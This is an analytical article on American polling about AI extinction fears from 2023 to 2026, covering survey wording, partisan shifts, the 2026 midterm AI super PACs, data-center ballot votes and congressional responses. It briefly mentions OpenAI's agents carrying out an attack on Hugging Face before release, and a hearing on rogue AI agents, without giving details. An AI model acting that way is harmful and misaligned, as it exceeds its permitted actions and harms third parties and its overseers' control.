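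The ordering matches what most senators said in 2023, and it affects which remedies make sense to people. Checking who uses a model doesn't stop it from causing trouble before its release, as OpenAI's agents did.

In other surveys, far fewer people worried about extinction than about more ordinary harms. In March 2026, 41% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that a technology would end the human race, but 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy. In the Annenberg survey, 69% expected AI to be bad for privacy over the next ten years, 61% for children's safety online and 58% for jobs, while 57% expected it to be good for medical research.

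YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens in August 2025 to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34% and a pandemic with 26%, so AI was not in the top three.

YouGov's 41% for "a technology" is a little odd. AI is a technology, so concern about any technology ending the human race should be at least as high as concern about AI alone. But in September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI in particular, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. News between the two polls must explain some of the difference. Naming AI may also bring a story to mind when "a technology" doesn't, much as mentioning loss of control seems to have raised researchers' estimates in the 2022 survey.

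Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was self-driving trucks taking his job. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which, he said, the robots "came back and killed everybody". He said people relate to that, and that he did not know where it would all end up.

### Shared fear or easy agreement

The public may have heard the warnings and believe them, or most people may have no settled view and agree with an alarming statement because a pollster presents it to them.

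There is good evidence of easy agreement in Yahoo/YouGov's own tables. Its respondents rated five predictions about AI, and a majority called every one of them likely:

| Prediction | Likely |
|---|---|
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 64% |
| AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it | 63% |
| AI will improve but never surpass human intelligence | 61% |
| AI will help solve problems like cancer and climate change | 60% |
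| AI will destroy humanity | 53% |

Since 63% and 61% add up to 124%, at least 24% of respondents must have said both that AI would become too intellectually advanced to control and that it would never surpass human intelligence. Both can be true, because people can lose control of things that are not smarter than they are, but it seems unlikely that a quarter of Americans had reasoned their way to that position.

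Only 47% said AI would have a mostly negative effect on humanity, fewer than said it was likely to destroy humanity. At least 6% must therefore have called destruction likely without expecting a mostly negative effect. They probably took "somewhat likely" to mean something like "I could see it happening". A person who gives AI a 30% chance of ending the world and a 50% chance of curing cancer might call both somewhat likely and say the overall effect would be mixed. If so, most of the 34% who answered "somewhat likely" were not predicting the end of the world.

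University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found something similar in October 2025, when 69.5% of 2,519 adults agreed that AI would have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. This is weaker evidence because AI could easily have both kinds of outcome.

General unease about AI may also influence answers about extinction. In March, an earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 80% of adults were concerned about AI in general and 38% were very concerned. In September, asked about human survival, 38% were again very concerned. The match could be a coincidence, but if people were weighing extinction separately, the two figures would probably differ noticeably.

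The answer choices also affect the results. Pew Research Center (2026) lets people say they are more concerned than excited about AI, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% were mainly concerned, far below Quinnipiac's 80%, because 37% chose "equally". None of the extinction questions offered a hopeful answer of that kind.

An analyst from the think tank ITIF had told Schumer's forum that doomsday scenarios were mostly speculation. In 2026, ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* accused the firm Blue Rose Research of building an AI poll from leading questions and false choices to test messages for Democrats. ITIF still conceded that the public's anxieties about AI were not manufactured.

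That concession seems right, and several results are hard to explain as just politeness toward a pollster. Most voters in The Argument's poll did not call extinction likely, so people will reject the idea when they don't believe it. Politico's pollster found that 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Harris voters, although Trump called the danger a hoax on the second of three days of interviews. People were also not simply deferring to the companies. About half thought AI leaders who warned of extinction meant it, but in Quinnipiac's poll 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

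People's general views of AI are also fairly stable. Annenberg interviewed most of the adults in its survey twice, about four months apart, and their two answers about AI's impact on the country correlated at 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. People who make up an answer on the spot don't repeat it that reliably. This shows the unease is real, but not that people have thought about extinction.

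A better test would be to ask people what worries them about AI and count how many mention extinction unprompted. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), for which 1,087 adults answered questions about AI aloud, argues for open-ended questions because multiple choice reduces contradictions and ambivalence to a single number. A checklist of feelings is a compromise between the two methods. When YouGov (2026) offered one in the spring, 54% of adult citizens said advances in AI made them cautious, 47% concerned, 23% scared and 23% hopeful.

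The three polls of adults with full results agree better at the ends of their scales than in their headlines:

| Poll | Strongest answer | Flattest rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | 20% very likely | 14% not likely at all |
| Politico, reported by The Express Tribune and Sputnik | 17% almost certain | 7% no risk |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 38% very concerned | 11% not concerned at all |

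When pollsters ask how likely extinction from AI is, a fifth of adults or slightly fewer give the most alarmed answer. Very few dismiss the danger outright, whatever the question. Everyone else falls in between, and the headline depends on where the pollster divides them.

The Argument's poll is the best evidence of how many voters expect extinction, which is about a quarter. In Yahoo/YouGov's poll, half of adults called it likely when they saw it on a list. Politico's poll suggests that most Americans don't consider the risk negligible, and Quinnipiac's suggests that most are uneasy about where AI is heading, often because of what other people might do with it. None of these polls shows that most Americans share Hinton's or Coxon's particular fear, but only about one American in ten would firmly agree with a politician who calls the whole idea a hoax.

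## How opinion changed from 2023 to 2026, and what changed it

Because answers depend so heavily on the question, comparing one pollster's figure from 2023 with another's from 2026 shows very little about whether fear of extinction has grown. Measuring a trend requires asking the same question in the same words. Such data is rare for opinion on AI, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out, but YouGov has a series on extinction dating from April 2023. In the spring of 2026, concern was almost exactly the same as at the start of the series, after a dip in between. By September, liberals were far more worried than in 2023, but conservatives were not.

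### The YouGov series

Twelve days after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) first asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about AI ending the human race. YouGov (2023) repeated the question with 1,989 adults that November. MarketingProfs reported the lowest reading, from late 2024. YouGov (2025) reported the next two readings, and YouGov's *AI* (2026) reported the one from spring 2026.

| Interviews | Very or somewhat concerned | Events since the previous reading |
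|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 46% | First reading |
| November 20, 2023 | 43% | One-sentence extinction statement; Biden's order |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 36% | Veto of SB 1047; Trump's election |
| March 2025 | 37% | Trump revokes Biden's order |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 43% | *AI 2027*; House vote to block state AI laws |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 45% | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*; call to prohibit superintelligence |
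| September 2026 | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives | Mythos; the Hugging Face attack; the employees' letter |

Some of this movement is chance. The polls since late 2024 each sampled about 1,100 people, with margins of error of roughly 4 points. The margin for the difference between two such polls is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, or about 5.5 points. The rise from 36% to 45% is well above that, the rise between March and June 2025 is only just above it, and the two-point rise that followed could easily be chance.

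Another YouGov question shows how much results can vary from poll to poll. The share of Americans who expected AI to have positive effects on society was 26% in June 2025, 32% in August (YouGov), 26% in January 2026 (YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026)) and 31% in April. It seems unlikely that optimism about AI actually rose, fell and rose again within ten months.

The starting figure is solid, though. In the first poll, respondents had just read a question mentioning "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have frightened them. So YouGov polled 1,000 new people a few days later, moved that question after the one on extinction, and listed AI among eight other things that might end humanity. The result was again 46%.

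YouGov's 41% from early 2026 does not belong in the series, because that question was about "a technology" rather than AI.

The share of adults who were very concerned was about the same in April 2026 (18%) as in April 2023 (19%), so three years of warnings in letters, books and hearings had not visibly increased it. The share who were not concerned at all rose from 17% to 23% during 2023 but was back at 16% by April 2026.

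### General unease

Pew Research Center asks a broader question, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 52% in August 2023, and 52% again in June 2026. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows that the 2021 version began by explaining what AI programs do, so strictly comparable figures start in December 2022, at 38%.

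The breakdown by age, from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), is more interesting than the total:

| More concerned than excited | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Ages 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
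| Ages 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Between 2022 and 2023 every age group became more concerned, by 13 to 16 points. After that overall concern hardly changed, but only because a 13-point rise among adults under 30 offset a 12-point fall among people aged 50 to 64.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% of Americans said AI does more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. This fall and recovery resembles YouGov's, and it suggests that fear of extinction eased in 2024 partly because people had come to view AI more favorably in general. But Pew's total shows no such change in attitudes, so the explanation is shaky. Among adults under 30, Gallup's figure rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, with the largest increase in the last year.

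Young adults' growing unease seems to be largely about work. The share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years in Pew's surveys, and from 62% to 75% in one year in Gallup's. Gallup also found that 41% of young adults had no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly, up from 29% a year earlier. Expected job losses cannot fully explain the unease, because people aged 50 to 64 also became slightly more likely to expect them while their general concern fell.

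Unease about AI in daily life is not a reliable measure of the fear of extinction. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of people 65 and over. In Pew's survey four months later, unease about AI in daily life was lowest among the youngest adults and highest among the oldest. People evidently distinguish between the two, at least to some extent.

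### Why liberals became more worried

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, according to YouGov, concern had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

Much of this change probably happened after April 2026. Suppose that liberals, conservatives and everyone else each make up a third of adults. If liberals had already been at 61% in April and conservatives at 44%, everyone else would have had to be at 30% to produce that month's national figure of 45%. For 2023, the same calculation puts everyone else at 42% or 51%, depending on which of that year's national readings one uses. A fall from either figure to 30% would be strangely steep.

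Party loyalty may explain only part of the change. Trump made AI dominance a national goal, so liberals may have come to see AI as his project. In mid-September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)). But conservatives' fear of extinction stayed the same, when it should have fallen if they had simply followed Trump. They also depart from him on other AI questions. Between the winter and summer of 2026, opposition to new local data centers rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, although the administration wants more built.

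Trump may still have influenced conservatives, even though their figure stayed at 44%. Both groups heard about the same attack by OpenAI's agents, and the conservative figure might have risen without his reassurances. But the poll result would be the same if conservatives had paid no attention.

Liberals may also fear what the people now in charge will do with AI. In a survey that ended on March 1, 2026, YouGov found that 29% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans trusted the US government to use technology responsibly. For the military, the figures were 47% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans. But distrust of the government doesn't easily explain opinion in 2023, when conservatives had little reason to trust the Biden administration yet were only three points more worried than liberals.

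A third possibility is that the left has soured on AI in general, and that this changed their answers about extinction. In August 2025, 43% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats felt negative about AI (YouGov). By April 2026, 51% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans expected AI to have negative effects on society. The two questions differ, so the timing of the reversal is approximate, but it came before the events of the summer.

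One result from the August 2025 survey seems to contradict this. When people could name up to three likely causes of human extinction, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI. But 56% of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, so fewer Democrats had a choice left for AI.

Liberals' growing dislike of AI and their distrust of the government probably made them more willing to believe the summer's alarming news. This is a guess, and to check it a pollster would have to ask the same liberals over time about their views of AI, their trust in the government and whether they believed the news.

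### Warnings, incidents and everyday life

YouGov's series shows no clear lasting rise after the big public warnings. It fell slightly between April and November 2023, although the heads of the leading companies signed the extinction statement in May. It rose by an insignificant two points between June 2025 and April 2026, a period that included Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the call to prohibit superintelligence. In each case, YouGov did not ask again until about five or six months after the warnings, so its polls would have missed a rise in fear that faded within weeks.

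The effect of the pause letter is harder to judge because YouGov's first poll came after it. Pew had polled earlier, and its measure of concern rose 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, by far its largest change among all adults. In those eight months, millions of people tried ChatGPT, OpenAI released GPT-4, and the pause letter, the extinction statement and Altman's Senate testimony all made the news. Any of these could have raised concern in every age group at once.

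Mythos, the model that frightened the White House, is a clearer test of how a new model alone affects public opinion. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 adults before and after Anthropic announced it in April 2026. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, and the margin of error allows for a rise of at most 2.4 points. The second round ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the results don't include any effect of that news.

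Over the same four months, opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition from 31% to 44%. People can drive past a data center and may blame it for their electricity bill, while only selected organizations could use Mythos. This suggests that things near people's homes affect their opinions more than news about a model does, although a question about building near someone's house will always be more sensitive to local events than one about the country's next ten years.

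The evidence on jobs points the other way. In April 2026 only 2% of Americans told YouGov that they had lost work or pay to AI, and 74% knew nobody who had. The share of workers worried about losing their own job or hours barely changed, from 35% in July 2023 to 36% in April 2026, but pessimism about jobs nationally grew. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% eleven months earlier. Pew and Gallup found smaller increases over similar or longer periods. YouGov (2026) found no increase between September 2025 and February 2026, when the share was 63%. People who expect others to lose work, but have not seen it happen, must be getting the idea largely from the news or conversation.

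Using AI also seems to affect the two kinds of worry differently. In June 2025, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society, about twice the share among all Americans. Yet in April 2023, 63% of frequent users were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. Age may explain much of that gap, since young people use AI more and were more afraid of extinction, but the gap still makes it hard to argue that using AI reduces that fear.

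By September 2026, OpenAI's disclosure, the employees' letter, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay had all come within eight weeks, too close together to separate their effects on opinion. *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026), an NPR report from September 15, said that fears of AI wiping out humanity had surged over the past week. Some people could say exactly what had frightened them. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes Molly Kinder, who was clearly frightened by the warnings. After taking her children to school, she read insiders' warnings on her phone and stopped abruptly a block away. Her account shows that the warnings could reach a parent without a pollster raising the subject, but not how many others they reached.

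More frequent polls would be of limited help in separating the effects of warnings from the effects of events, because the two are linked. The pause letter was a response to GPT-4. Amodei gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down, and many people probably learned of the attack from coverage of the warnings. Comparing people who had heard of Coxon with people who had not would not solve this either, since people already worried about AI are more likely to read about him. Separating the causes requires an experiment that randomly chooses which people receive a message and which do not.

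### A lecture at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Soares argued at a public event at Harvard that AI threatens humanity with extinction. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing might understand human values better. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after the event.

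About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, and the calculation used the midpoint of each.

| Familiarity with the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
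| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| All matched participants | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, although 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Agreement with the one-sentence statement of 2023 started at 93%, which left little room for an increase, and rose to 96%. The same sentence had drawn agreement from 70% of voters in a national poll in July 2023 and from about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

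This audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and began with estimates about three times the average of 16% that AI researchers gave in 2023. A talk that moves such people from 50% to 57% might have no effect, or a larger one, on someone who starts at 2%. There was no control group, so part of the rise could come from answering the same question twice, or from wanting to be agreeable after a talk. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if people who weren't persuaded were more likely to skip the second, the average would rise without anyone changing their mind. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author.

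Kestin and Soares think the changes were real because people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. An audience carried along by a good speaker could show the same pattern. Comparing people by their familiarity with the subject is more informative. Newcomers' estimates rose most and experts' did not rise, as one would expect if the arguments were new to the newcomers and familiar to the experts. But there were only ten experts, and two of them account for the entire fall in that group's estimates.

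### Randomized tests

YouGov ran a small one in its second poll of April 2023. It divided the 1,000 respondents at random into three groups and asked each whether it supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development:

| What the question included | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| The open letter's warning of "profound risks" | 61% | 19% |
| The warning and a reply from critics | 60% | 20% |

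With about 330 people in each group, a four-point difference could easily be due to chance. The warning may have had a small effect or none, and the critics' reply did not noticeably undo it. YouGov's first poll, a few days earlier, found 69% support using the version with only the warning. Support was eight points lower in the second poll, but the sample and the order of the questions had also changed, so the drop may not reflect a change in opinion. Comparing random groups within a single poll is much more useful because it avoids these differences.

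*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the nationally representative 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS). People who perceived more risk from AI were more likely to support slowing it down or banning some of it outright, and people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. But a survey taken once cannot show that frightening someone would change the policies they support. People who dislike technology companies may both perceive more risk from AI and want to restrain it.

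A message about jobs may work better on some audiences. Bullock and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Heinrich and Witko in which presenting AI as a replacement for workers raised support for regulating it, but only among people who knew more about technology. The extinction headlines in the Hoes and Gilardi experiments slightly raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, but participants read them only once and answered straight away. In September 2026, people who were building the technology repeated their warnings for weeks, while the president called the warnings a hoax.

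## Whether the fear affects priorities and votes

The fear of extinction from AI has low *salience*, meaning that it matters little when people rank problems or vote, even if they express it when a pollster asks. In The Argument's poll, 27% of registered voters thought extinction likely. Jain reports that only 6% named AI when asked for their top two issues, and that 25% of all voters called extinction likely without naming AI. So about nine in ten of the people who expected extinction thought at least two other issues mattered more.

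About 2% of voters both expected extinction and named AI as a top issue, which leaves 4% who named AI but did not expect extinction. AI was therefore a top issue for about 7% of the voters who expected extinction (2 out of 27) and about 5% of those who didn't (4 out of 73). Because these percentages are rounded, the two rates could easily be equal. Expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter ranked AI highly.

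### Rankings in November 2026

The Argument's June poll came before the summer's alarming news, but the November 3 midterms give some idea of voters' priorities afterward. Voters in NBC's exit polls were most concerned with the economy (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*), but 56% said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote (Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*). *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) similarly reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not their most crucial issue.

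The Argument made people choose two issues, while someone answering an exit poll can call half a dozen things a major factor, so the 56% does not mean that salience rose ninefold after June. The NBC figure also combines AI with data centers, so it counts voters angry about their electricity bills along with those frightened by Coxon's post. AI mattered to a lot of voters in November, but the exit polls don't show how many of them had extinction in mind.

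### Why people who expect extinction rank it low

Some respondents who agreed with the warnings may not mean it, and may have agreed only because a pollster raised the subject. The usual test of sincerity is a bet, but that wouldn't work here because nobody could collect if humans went extinct. Pollsters could check by asking the same people again some months later.

Others may want AI slowed down but have no obvious party to vote for. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that in late September, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. The lack of an obvious party explains people's votes better than how they rank the country's problems, since they can call a problem the worst without expecting either party to solve it. An experiment could describe invented candidates, assign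 them AI policies at random, and test whether people who expect extinction choose the candidate who would restrain AI even when they dislike that candidate's tax policy.

Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical for people who don't see AI's effects in their own lives. Voters in their poll opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most present. Jain compared the situation to abortion, where polls had not shown how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022 until it happened. Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI a priority.

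The small crisis in the summer of 2026 did little to make Americans more worried about AI in their own lives. In September, 53% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. To test the remoteness explanation properly, a pollster would ask people when they expect extinction. If the explanation is right, those who say within ten years should rank AI higher than those who say someday.

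Finally, people may put nearer problems first. Someone can sincerely expect AI to end humanity and still worry more about this month's rent. A poll that asks only for people's top two issues can miss their concern about AI. If pollsters let people divide 100 points among all the issues they care about, AI might get a fair number of points from people who never put it in their top two. The economy's lead in the exit polls fits this explanation, but it is weak evidence because the economy leads in many elections.

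Each of the four explanations probably applies to some people. But in The Argument's poll, people who expected extinction were barely more likely to name AI than people who didn't. If the threat's remoteness and more immediate concerns such as rent were the full explanation, the gap should have been noticeable. The small gap suggests that many of the 27% hold the belief loosely. This conclusion rests on one poll, and on only about 60 people who both expected extinction and named AI. Repeating the same questions now would be well worth the money.

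### What people want done

The public is much less ambivalent about what should be done. In September, 86% of adults told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9% disagreed. Ninety-one percent thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. That fits the CBS News poll earlier that month, in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

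An AP-NORC poll found that majorities of both parties, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly. Only 8% of all adults thought it was developing too slowly. The White House's main argument is competition with China, but slightly fewer than half of adults made that a high priority, according to Ortutay and Sanders, compared with about eight in ten for protecting workers or keeping AI under human control. In the same poll, 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI.

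People can support AI safety standards without fearing extinction. In Quinnipiac's poll, 25% were not very concerned, or not concerned at all, about AI threatening human survival. Since 86% supported the standards, at least 11% of adults must have supported them without that fear. Distrust of AI companies is another obvious reason for support. Forty-five percent had no trust at all in the companies' leaders, 29% had not much, and 3% had a lot. Someone who distrusts Altman and Amodei has a good reason to want an outsider to check their products, whether or not those products could kill anyone.

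These preferences also require very little sacrifice from respondents. Quinnipiac's question included a tradeoff, slower development, but most people would not notice it. A candidate could agree with 86% of the public on AI standards and still lose easily to an opponent with a better plan for grocery prices.

### Two networks of donors and a primary in New York

Both sides of the debate over AI regulation spent heavily in 2026, mostly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The industry's main network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that it has raised $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, and from the firm Andreessen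 Horowitz and its two founders. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, and its nonprofit arm has received $40 million from Anthropic. Each network has one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans.

Gage reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on campaigns by November 6, with $27.9 million coming from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want tighter rules. The $44.4 million is a poor measure of concern about extinction because it includes spending by groups such as the Guardrails Alliance, which has teachers' unions among its donors and objects mainly to who controls AI.

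The two networks fought hardest in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. Alex Bores, a state assemblymember, had co-written the RAISE Act, the AI safety law that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses federal records and gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, which was 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

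Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result replaced one advocate of AI rules with another. Public First had spent almost twice as much and lost. The race is weak evidence about whether fear of AI wins votes, because voters who cared about AI safety could choose either candidate and because it took place before the summer's events.

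The networks then pulled back, and Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the committees had noticed how much the public disliked AI. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, said the companies had underestimated public anger about data centers and about systems that their own makers said would take jobs and "maybe kill us all". In October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

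### The November results

Democrats won control of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats. That makes the AI networks' record hard to interpret, because most candidates won or lost along with their party. The table covers the general election candidates Gage names for the two main networks, but not the safe seats where Leading the Future also spent money.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
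|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (light regulation) | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |
| Public First (stronger safeguards) | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |

All five Democrats won, whichever network backed them, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Party explains these results far better than AI policy does. In Florida's 25th District, the industry network, Leading the Future, backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and the safety network, Public First, backed the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, even though the night was widely described as a defeat for the AI industry.

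Scott Wiener, one of the winning candidates Public First backed, will represent San Francisco in Congress. He wrote SB 1047, the country's best-known bill on AI catastrophe, and his victory shows that writing it did not end his political career, at least in a heavily Democratic city.

Leaving out safe seats matters because backing the winners there can make any political committee look persuasive. A spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

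The Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together attacked ten candidates with ties to the AI industry, and all ten lost. The groups' lists add up to 11 targets because both included Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a terrible year for their party. The national swing cannot explain the defeat of the tenth, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, but one case is weak evidence that the attacks worked.

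People on both sides still treated the results as a verdict on AI. Spicer (2026), Trump's former press secretary, wrote in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* that the party had lost ground on AI safety and should turn Trump's accord with the companies into law. Brad Carson of Public First said, "We showed our might." Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gave more credit to anger about data centers, an explanation that the exit polls support better.

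### What the advertisements were about

Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that ads from both Leading the Future and Public First often did not mention AI. Public First would have had every reason to advertise the fear of an AI catastrophe if it moved many votes. Leading the Future funded an ad in Utah that praised the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", and another in Texas that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees likewise praised or criticized Trump depending on the audience.

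This is better evidence of what voters care about than most polls, because a campaign that guesses wrong wastes its money. It doesn't prove that warnings of catastrophe would have failed. Both networks wanted to elect friendly legislators, and they may only have concluded that other subjects were a more reliable way to do it.

Candidates and parties did talk about technology. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads about the tech industry in 136 races for Congress and governor, from 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones. It had found only two ads that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. The usual complaints were that tech companies and data centers raise the cost of living, or that the companies buy favors in Washington. Mary Peltola, running for the Senate in Alaska, blamed data centers for rising bills. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her Republican opponent,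 Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and beat her, although Leading the Future's affiliates had spent $4.8 million on Graham's side.

Warnings about AI's dangers were a minor theme in the ads. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and wanted to show that its message was popular, so it had no obvious reason to play down such warnings. But it searched for terms such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "online safety", and its published list has no term for extinction or superintelligence, so it could have missed an ad that said only that AI might kill everyone. "Dangers" can also mean deepfakes or chatbots that harm children.

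Even the ads about technology were a small share of political advertising. Tech Oversight cites estimates of $60 million in spending on them, about half a percent of the $11 billion Koltai reports for all political ads. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reports that Democrats added a $4 million campaign in four close House districts in the last week to test whether anxiety about AI would influence voters. The late timing suggests the party was still unsure whether it would.

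### Data centers on the ballot

Local votes on data centers let people act on a complaint about AI without choosing a party. On November 3, towns and counties in ten states held 41 votes on restricting data centers, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, put conditions on large developers that seek tax breaks, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

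Opponents of AI data centers had mostly practical complaints. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, 65% of adults opposed an AI data center in their community. Of the opponents, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. Local opponents in November also complained about air pollution, the news site Capital B reported.

Quinnipiac offered only those three reasons, so respondents couldn't choose fear of AI itself. Some voters may well have wanted to slow AI down by blocking data centers. But the votes make much more sense as an attempt to protect household budgets and local water than as an attempt to prevent human extinction, because a town that rejects a data center mainly moves it somewhere else, where it can train the same model.

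It is hard for even a strong grievance to change a vote for Congress. Large majorities in every Senate battleground told CBS News that they opposed a data center nearby, including most Republicans, who still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. A ballot measure let them vote against a data center without voting against their party. None of the 41 ballot measures concerned superintelligence, so people who feared it had no similar way to vote against it.

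## What Congress did after the warnings of September 2026

Congress passed no law in response to the warnings. But by early December 2026, members of both parties had proposed controls that few politicians would have discussed a year earlier, including limits on how fast companies may let AI improve itself. The months in between included a panicked week, stalled Senate talks, a hearing on rogue AI agents, and an election that gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027.

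### The first week

Jacob Coxon posted his resignation on Tuesday, September 8. The next day Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wrote on X that Congress should hold a special session on AI. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee, a temporary panel on a single subject. By Friday dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action.

Members of Congress disagreed about what to do. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, said that he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had co-sponsored an AI safety bill, wanted "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and said the country needed AI to flourish.

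Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed little urgency. Solender reported that the House had four session days left before a six-week recess and the election, and that Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centers. Many Democrats were also looking past the election. Joe Morelle of New York wanted AI to be a top priority in the next Congress. Greg Landsman of Ohio thought regulating AI would be much easier than fixing the deficit, since even the industry wanted regulation. He was too optimistic, because neither the companies nor his own party had agreed on which regulation they wanted.

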